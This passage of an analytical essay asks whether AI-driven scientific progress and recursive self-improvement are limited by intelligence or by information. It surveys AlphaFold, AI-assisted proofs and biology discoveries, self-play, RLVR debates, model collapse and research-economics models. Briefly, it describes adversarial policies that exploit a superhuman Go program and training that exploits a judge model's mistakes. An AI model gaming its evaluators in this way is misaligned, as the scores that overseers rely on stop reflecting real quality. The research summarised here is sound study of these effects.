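A later experiment suggests that a good learner can do well with much less data. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) retrained a copy of AlphaFold on smaller samples. With 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, it was almost as accurate as with the full set. With only 1,000, it did about as well as the first AlphaFold.

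The archive reached 10,000 structures around the year 2000, so a team that knew how to build AlphaFold might in principle have succeeded about 20 years earlier. This gives some support to Davidson's view that better learning reduces the need for data. But the team would have lacked the computers and had far fewer related sequences to compare. The early structures were also less varied than a random sample of the modern archive. Determining those 10,000 structures would still have cost about a billion dollars.

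For many proteins, the amino acid chain and the laws of physics determine the shape, but biologists couldn't calculate it, so they measured it. AlphaFold then learned from those measurements to predict the shapes of other proteins with little computation.

### Rising effort per advance

Individual cases can't show whether thinking or evidence limits science as a whole. Economists have tried to measure how much research each advance takes. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use the equation

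growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while economic growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

The same thing happened in narrower fields. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In medicine, each new type of drug came to require about five times as much research as in 1970.

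People who think intelligence is the limit can easily explain this. Earlier scientists drew the easy conclusions, the remaining ones are harder, and adding more people of the same ability is a poor substitute for better minds. Each generation also has more to learn before it can contribute, and an AI that could absorb a whole field might avoid much of that effort.

The figures fit equally well with the view that information is the limit, because earlier scientists also did the easy experiments. Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus with equipment that fitted on a bench, whereas physicists needed a 27-kilometre ring to find the Higgs boson. Bloom and colleagues measure total spending, which combines researchers' salaries with the cost of laboratories, so their figures can't separate the two explanations. It would help to know whether spending on experiments has risen faster than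 spending on salaries in each field.

Falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion either. The research needed to double chip density rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, which is only about 14% per doubling. If each doubling had also doubled the rate of research, the next would have taken a little over half as long. In fact, people did the research, and companies had to hire more of them to keep the pace steady.

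### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes an intermediate position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and asks how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task. He argues that the returns diminish where experiments are slow, data are scarce or the system is chaotic. Legal rules and human habits can also hold progress back, and no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics.

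Chaotic systems are the clearest case of a limit set by information, because small errors in them grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only ten days. Once the calculations are exact, a more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements can't do better.

But Amodei, like *Think Twice*, expects more intelligent researchers to get round many of the other limits over time by developing quicker tests and better instruments. He thinks a small number of such tools have driven much of the progress in biology and that talented people could have found many of them sooner. His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA in the 1980s, but nobody used them to edit genes until about 25 years later.

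He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a tenfold speedup. By the formula for waiting and thinking, unavoidable waiting would have to take up less than a tenth of the original time. Human trials often take more than half of a drug's development time, so they would have to become much shorter too.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs don't work very well. This is partly right. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the size of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients, and a company can recruit them sooner. Better drug design can therefore reduce how much information a trial has to collect, but it doesn't help much in finding out whether the drug causes harm after ten years.

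His position is more plausible than either extreme because it allows the answer to differ between fields. It is also hard to test, since any delay could count as a limit that intelligence has not yet overcome. AI systems began to make discoveries in 2026, and their first results allow a comparison between mathematics, which needs no new observations, and biology, which does.

### AI in mathematics

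On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average published result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question about which problems are hard for computers.

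Mathematicians have not verified most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released. OpenAI withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported, and revised 14 more. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that still only about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

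How much help the model had is also uncertain. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, treats this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

A later result is much more secure. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It says where a certain function equals zero, and this determines how evenly prime numbers are spread. Alpöge's proof was a Lean program of 17 million lines. Dozens of people compiled it and several independent programs checked it, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence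 that it was correct. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.)

The axioms of mathematics already determined whether the Riemann hypothesis was true when Riemann proposed it in 1859, so mathematicians needed no more information about the world to prove it. They failed to find a proof for 167 years because they could not do the necessary reasoning. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude found one in about six weeks, with Alpöge steering the search towards particular approaches. He says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

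They did not start from the axioms alone, though. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built (72news.ru's *FT*, 2026). Her point suggests that a clever system with no mathematical library would have needed far longer. It doesn't make observation any more important, because those structures came mostly from earlier thought.

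Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The shorter version proves the same theorems but is easier to study, so it contains more usable information for people. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, reduces the argument to 13 hypotheses in classical language but doesn't yet prove any of them.

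Mathematics has two advantages for AI. It needs no new observations, and a computer can often check the answer. Progress slows when a computer can't. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. But the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Even a formal check can leave work for people. A team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, uses a different proof from the accompanying paper.

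### AI in biology

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had discovered an enzyme system with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching genetic databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 possible examples, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems, and narrowed those to about 20. One copy noticed a regular pattern of repeats, somewhat like those in CRISPR, next to the gene for an unusual enzyme.

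Neither the search nor the first test needed new data. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) describes how Anthropic's team reexamined data from a 2022 experiment in which other scientists had recorded the RNA that a virus produces while it infects bacteria. The team found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, then saw the same thing when they put the repeats into bacteria in their own laboratory. They still don't know what the system does, or whether the supposed enzyme works as an enzyme.

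Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't see those conversations, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

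Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this from the published evidence. If Anthropic is right, Claude found in 21 hours what skilled biologists had also found in existing data, which supports the view that databases contain unnoticed discoveries. If Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude may have relied on information from the people it was said to have outpaced. Either way, the system's function is still unknown, and finding it will take experiments.

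Anthropic's next result shows how much work remains after a search. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles that scientists discovered in rat cells in 1986 and whose purpose is still unknown. Claude helped search a database of 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in 29 large groups of bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that when the team put candidate genes into bacteria, fifteen produced protein that the team could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles. The team had to make the proteins to find out which ones would form particles.

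Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search result, because earlier studies had hinted at it. He saw the experimental proof as the advance. Yuzhen Ye of Indiana University thinks the work depended on ordinary laboratory biology at least as much as on AI. Other scientists have yet to review the paper.

The two fields therefore differ as Kelly's criticism of thinkism would predict. Claude could help finish a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859, but its searches in biology ended with candidates that still needed laboratory testing. Anthropic says in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast.

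The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic formed its biology group only in the spring of 2026, so its members have had little time for slow experiments, while AI companies have worked on mathematics for years. Some of the difficulty in biology also comes from poorly organised data. Luebbert's *agents in biology* reports that AI agents often made mistakes when they collected virus sequences from a public database, but a better retrieval tool raised their accuracy to nearly 100%. The agents needed a reliable way to get information that somebody had already collected, rather than more intelligence or new experiments.

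### A biased sample

These cases are all discoveries that somebody made, so both the evidence and the reasoning must have been good enough by then. Historians can't list the discoveries that a better mind would have made from the evidence of the time but that are still unmade. This omission could make intelligence look less important than it is. Famous stories of insight have the opposite bias, because people remember the theorist who was right and forget those who were wrong.

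In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain why Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. He later used much the same reasoning on Mercury and concluded that unseen matter, perhaps a planet, lay close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for this planet, which they called Vulcan, for decades, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier's method was sound both times, and astronomers could find out which conclusion was true only by looking through telescopes.

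Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but he spent most of his last 30 years looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, and failed. He may have lacked necessary information, since physicists were still discovering the forces inside the atomic nucleus, or the problem may have been too hard for him. Anyone who studies only his work up to 1915 will overestimate what someone that intelligent can do by thinking.

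Simultaneous discoveries can follow from new ideas as well as new measurements, so they don't by themselves show that a lack of information had been limiting science. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. If several people reach the same result soon after some new evidence appears, the evidence was probably what had been missing. But the list also includes calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed from earlier mathematics.

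A better sample would start from questions chosen before anyone knew the answers, and would include the failures. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 problems come close. If each of the 372 groups of results correctly answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show what kinds of mathematics are still too hard for it.

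For the other sciences, researchers could train a model only on documents from before a certain date and ask it about later discoveries, though keeping every later document out of the training data would be difficult. If the model reached a discovery without the experiments that had led people to it, the older evidence must have been sufficient. A failure would prove much less, because a better model might succeed with the same evidence.

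## What AI systems trained on their own output show

AI developers can control exactly what information a system receives, whereas historians can't rerun a discovery with less evidence. If a system improves when trained only on its own output, it has done so without new information. Some of these experiments have worked and others have failed, depending mostly on what was used to judge the outputs.

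### AlphaZero

The best-known success is DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). DeepMind gave it the rules of each game, including what counts as a win, but no human games or advice. It started by playing at random.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network looks at a position and estimates how promising each legal move is and who will probably win. Learning then works like this:

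1. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations, using the network's estimates to choose which to follow.
2. It counts how often the search tried each move. These counts are usually a better guide than the network's first impression, because the search has looked at what happens next.
3. It plays a move and repeats the process until the rules decide the game.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first impression of each position moves closer to the search's counts, and its forecast moves closer to the actual result.
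5. The improved network then guides a better search.

Apart from a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where *v* is the network's forecast, *z* is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), *p(a)* is the probability the network gave to move *a*, and *π(a)* is that move's share of the search's counts.

AlphaZero relies heavily on search. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go in much the same way. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated it 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. On that scale, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Search therefore finds much better moves than the network suggests on its own, and training gradually teaches the network what the search has found.

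AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many games. AlphaZero needed no outside information after training began, but it used about 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games.

Games suit this method unusually well. The program can simulate them perfectly and determine the winner from the rules without error. Even random play sometimes ends in checkmate, so the program has something to learn from at the start, whereas a language model that started by typing random letters would almost never produce a correct proof. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games at the right difficulty.

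Self-play can still leave gaps in what a program learns. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly from self-play. The attacker lost to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, largely by getting it to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. The rules of Go scored KataGo's training games perfectly, but those games apparently included too few of these positions.

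### Recognising a good answer

Most questions that people put to language models have no rules that declare a winner. A model can still learn from its own answers if it recognises good ones better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation–verification gap and define it as

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f).

*J(f)* is the average score of model *f*'s answers, and the first term is the average score of the answers left after model *g* filters them. In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model.

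Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right. When it judges those answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 24 percentage points over the original 40%. Training on the accepted answers could bring the model close to 64%. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and it would have nothing to learn from.

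Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model saw four worked examples, wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The researchers used the correct answers to measure the gap. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap, while larger ones could usually improve on their own answers. As a share of the room left for improvement, the gap grew with the amount of computation used in the model's original training.

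The results on other tasks depended on what it takes to check an answer. Small sudoku puzzles are easy to check, and filtering raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters from about 9% to 26%. Smaller models gained nothing, because even checking a sudoku takes some reasoning. On 3,610 factual questions, filtering raised accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model in the Qwen-2 family, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know who won an election can't work it out by reasoning, so it can't recognise the correct answer either.

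The gains also ran out quickly. When the researchers repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some of the first round's apparent gain came from learning to present answers in the required format. The models also became less likely to find a correct answer when given many attempts, perhaps because they had rejected rare correct answers.

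A better verifier helped, but a better generator's mistakes were harder for the verifier to detect. This is a problem for recursive self-improvement, which requires the verifier to improve along with the generator.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest one reason why a model can recognise answers that it doesn't normally give. A language model writes one word at a time, and choosing the most likely next word doesn't always lead to the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model gives "A" a 60% chance of being the first word and splits that evenly among ten endings, so each complete answer has a 6% chance. It gives "B" a 40% chance, but follows it with the same ending nine times out of ten, so that answer has a 36% chance. A model that always picks the most likely next word will start with "A" and miss the 36% answer.

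A language model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable answer can require an enormous search. Huang and colleagues therefore have the model write many answers, then train it on the one to which it gives the highest probability, a method they call *sharpening*. Sharpening makes knowledge hidden in the model easier to reach, but they accept that it can't create information the model lacked, because that would violate the data processing inequality.

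The researchers tested this by training models on the most probable of 50 answers to each question. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by about 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school mathematics, compared with its usual word-by-word answers. No person or program marked the training answers. But the researchers chose model and task combinations that already looked promising, and they reported the best version saved during each training run, so the figures are probably optimistic.

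Sharpening also works only if the model sometimes produces the good answer. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples this kind of method needs grows roughly in proportion to the average of 1/π, where π is the probability the model gives its best answer. If the best answer appears once in 1,000 attempts, the model must write about 1,000 answers to find it. In theory, a method that explores more deliberately can sometimes need far fewer samples. The most probable answer may still be wrong if the model has learned a common misconception.

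Later work suggests that a model's own judgement can be useful but is an unreliable substitute for outside feedback. Chen and colleagues' survey describes research by Tan and others, who found that a model rewarded for its own confidence tends to reinforce its most confident mistakes. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites evidence that models often get worse when they revise their reasoning without outside feedback. However, Chen and colleagues also report that a method called Self-Verified Distillation improved performance in mathematics, science and coding using only unlabelled questions.

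### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Companies get larger gains from reinforcement learning with an outside verifier, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. In 2025, researchers began to argue over whether this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, a model could soon run out of things to learn from practice and would need new information to improve further.

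Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training, giving each up to hundreds of attempts at a problem and sometimes more. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

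1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The models had up to 32 billion parameters, and the problems covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts per problem, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version did.

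An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves the first problem in 5% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises its success rate on the first to 60% but lowers its rate on the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. But in 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

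Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models had solved. The original model had solved 25 of these and had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model was already fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions.

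Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. The distilled model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts. This supports the view that information is the limit, since the stronger model supplied reasoning that the original lacked. But the original models also had a lot of unused ability. For each of six training algorithms, the trained model's success rate on one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the original's when allowed 256 attempts. Training could therefore improve models a great deal even if it only made them more reliable at problems they can already sometimes solve.

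Another experiment supports the view that much of the improvement comes from ability already in the model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, which contained no information about which answers were right. The model's score on a standard test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families mostly gained little or nothing from random rewards, so researchers who test only Qwen models may overestimate how much models learn from a verifier.

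### Longer training and better feedback

The first researchers to reply attributed the earlier results to how the models were trained rather than to the method itself. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on about 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science and logic. On some tasks, it solved problems that the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. But the training used answers or tests for a wide range of problems, and the model had previously learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

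More informative feedback can also help with the problem Patel described, that a model learns nothing from pass-or-fail training if it never succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), researchers first rewarded a model for the share of tests that each of its programs passed, until it occasionally wrote one that passed them all. They then rewarded only complete success. For about 450 steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, then it suddenly found a strategy that worked and went on to solve nearly all the problems.

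This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things it couldn't do before. The tests provided the information about what worked. Partial scores provide more information than a single pass-or-fail result, because a program that passes seven of ten tests is evidently closer to correct than one that passes none. But the tests didn't contain the strategy, so the model had to find it by trial and error.

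Others objected to how Yue and colleagues measured success. According to *Learning from Less* (2026), Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also right, and concluded that training does expand reasoning ability. This stricter test addresses the risk of lucky guesses in mathematics, but it can't easily explain the similar results in programming.

Models appear to gain some abilities and lose others during the same training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a Qwen model with seven billion parameters had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems,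 its average success rate on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

This happens because much of the training is on problems the model can already solve. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem in 256 attempts, so more practice on it doesn't increase the number of problems solved in 256 attempts and may crowd out other approaches. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so it learned by avoiding its mistakes. On harder tests, it then solved more problems in 256 attempts than the original model.

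Some of these gains are small. With the recommended method, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three larger tests, the change was less than half a percentage point. A model that fails a problem 256 times may also still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

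*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the original model rarely solves. If a correct approach works in 2% of attempts, there is an 85% chance that eight attempts will all fail. Training can then settle on a wrong approach before the correct one has turned up. The model loses information it already had, and better algorithms could reduce that loss.

A stronger teacher can help with such problems too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds the limit of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond that limit, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. With this method, models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families solved more problems within 256 attempts. The teacher's guidance is outside information,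 so the method could help a weaker model catch up, but it doesn't show how the strongest model would improve.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new composite skills by improving steps that the model can already perform. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve a 30-step problem about once in 44,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed more than once in five attempts. One could call this greater reliability, since the model could already perform every step, or a new ability, since it almost never solved the whole problem before. The label matters little for self-improvement, because a system that can now solve such problems can use the solutions to attempt harder ones.

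### A model that sets its own exercises

A long training run eventually uses up the problems people have supplied. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own problems.

Each exercise involves a short computer program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that the exercise is valid and the answer is right. The same model sets the exercises and solves them, starting from a single program that returns its input.

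The model receives a reward for setting useful exercises as well as for solving them. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting an exercise is 1 − *s*, or zero if no attempt succeeds. The reward is therefore 0.875 for an exercise solved once in eight attempts and zero for one solved every time. This pushes the model towards exercises that are hard but possible, somewhat as playing an equally strong opponent gave AlphaZero games that were hard but winnable.

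A Qwen coding model with seven billion parameters raised its average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on three programming tests, and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests. Its mathematics score rose even though none of the training exercises were mathematics problems in the usual sense. Overall, the model did slightly better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

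But "absolute zero" describes only this last stage of training. The model had already learned from vast amounts of human code and text, and people had chosen the three kinds of exercise. The random-reward experiment also suggests that some of the improvement in mathematics may have been ability the Qwen model already had. A Llama model trained in the same way gained only about three points overall. So the Absolute Zero experiment shows that a broadly trained model with a perfect checker can keep improving without new problems from people, but not that the earlier training was unnecessary.

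It is also unclear how long such improvement could last. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe evidence that self-play collapses unless something controls which exercises enter the training data and keeps the reward tied to reality. Models that set their own exercises also tend to settle on a narrow range that earns rewards. Checking exercises with a Python interpreter can filter out invalid ones, but not those that aren't worth doing.

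### Model collapse

The best-known failures come from training with no checker. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, started with a language model of 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then trained the next version on a set of texts of the same size that the model had written, and repeated the process with each new version. When they kept none of the original articles, each generation tended to be worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

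Models trained on their own output lose rare things first. A phrase with a one in a million chance of appearing at each opportunity has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample with a million opportunities. Zenil's formula describes this decay, and errors in each model's learning add to it.

Although the experiment was realistic in some ways, it unrealistically discarded all the old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, the model got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it. They tried this with language models that wrote children's stories, and with models of images and molecules. Errors grew when new output replaced the old data, but adding the output to the old data prevented the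 collapse.

They could prove this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first generation has an average error of *E*, replacing the data each time raises the error to *nE* after *n* generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) E = (π²/6) E ≈ 1.64E.

When each generation's output is added to the existing training data, the newest data make up only 1/*n* of the total at generation *n*, so their noise contributes about 1/*n*² to the error. After 100 generations, the error is less than 1.64 times the original, compared with 100 times when each generation's output replaces the earlier data.

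The same year, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny share of synthetic data can cause collapse, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain as the point where enlarging the training set no longer improves the model. This finding is more pessimistic, but the two results are compatible, because keeping the old data can stop a model's error from growing without reducing it.

The collapsing models were trained to imitate whatever their predecessors wrote, including the mistakes, whereas the rules of the game determined all of AlphaZero's results. Davidson's hope that AI could produce its own high-quality training data therefore depends on how well the good examples can be picked out.

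### Tasks without a perfect checker

Chen and colleagues rank checks by how far a developer can trust them. Proof checkers come first, followed by software tests, models trained or instructed to act as judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answer. In the papers they surveyed, the systems that improved most tended to use the more trusted checks, though Chen and colleagues present this as a pattern in the literature rather than a measured law.

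Models that act as judges extend self-training to essays, advice and other work that no program can mark. They agree with human judges about 80% of the time in one well-known test. But that figure describes ordinary answers, and training looks for whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large model as a stand-in for human opinion, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then selected answers that the smaller judges liked. The true gain in quality followed roughly

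R = d(α − βd),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the judge. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. A better judge moves the peak further out, so the system can improve for longer before it needs new human opinions.

The results on open-ended work have been mixed. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation in which nine models revised their own drafts. The revisions made the translations more fluent but improved their accuracy less consistently. On another test, instructions written by people raised the success rate of AI agents by 16.2 points, while instructions written by the models themselves brought no measurable gain. Later systems try to improve model-written instructions by testing and revising them, which again requires some way to tell whether the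 instructions work.

Training on programming exercises also improved models' mathematics, which suggests that skills learned on checkable tasks can carry over to others. But both subjects depend on exact reasoning and have tests with definite answers, so these experiments provide much less evidence about skills such as judging what a customer wants. Song and colleagues found almost nothing to gain from self-improvement on factual questions.

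However, a system may need only occasional outside checks. In the study *The Mirror Loop*, described by Chen and colleagues, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly just rephrased themselves. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again. The study measured how much the answers changed, not whether they improved, and nobody has yet established how much outside checking a system needs to keep improving.

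## What AI research itself shows

AI researchers mostly test ideas by training models and measuring the results, because theory rarely predicts them. A fixed stock of processors therefore limits how many experiments a company can run, however many researchers it has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the other 90% on training that didn't directly shape a public product, which the paper counts as experiments.

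A shortage of computing power is partly a shortage of information, because it limits how many ideas researchers can test. People who expect this shortage to prevent an intelligence explosion think automated researchers would have far more ideas than they could test. Those who disagree think better researchers would need fewer tests.

### Unlimited researchers, fixed computers

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, which they usually apply to workers and machinery. For AI research it reads

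Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where *Y* is the pace of progress, *L* is research labour (human or automated), *K* is the computing power available for research and α is the weight on labour. The number ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. Economists call this a *constant elasticity of substitution* formula, because ρ stays the same however much of either input there is.

If ρ is above zero, labour and computing power are substitutes, and more labour can speed up progress without limit. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and progress has a maximum speed. We can find this maximum by measuring *L*, *K* and *Y* relative to today, so that each starts at 1, and giving the two inputs equal weight.

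1. With computing power fixed at 1, the formula becomes Y = (½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ).
2. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows.
3. *Y* therefore approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(−1/ρ).

The ceiling is 32 (2⁵) times today's pace if ρ is −0.2, about 6 times if ρ is −0.4, and only twice if ρ is −1. The table shows how quickly progress approaches these ceilings as a company adds researchers.

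| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

The choice of ρ makes little difference over the first tenfold increase in labour, but much more after that. The ceilings also depend on giving the inputs equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends efficiently, each input's weight should match its share of spending, and they cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Giving labour a weight of one third lowers the ceilings from 32, 5.7 and 2 to about 7.6, 2.8 and 1.5.

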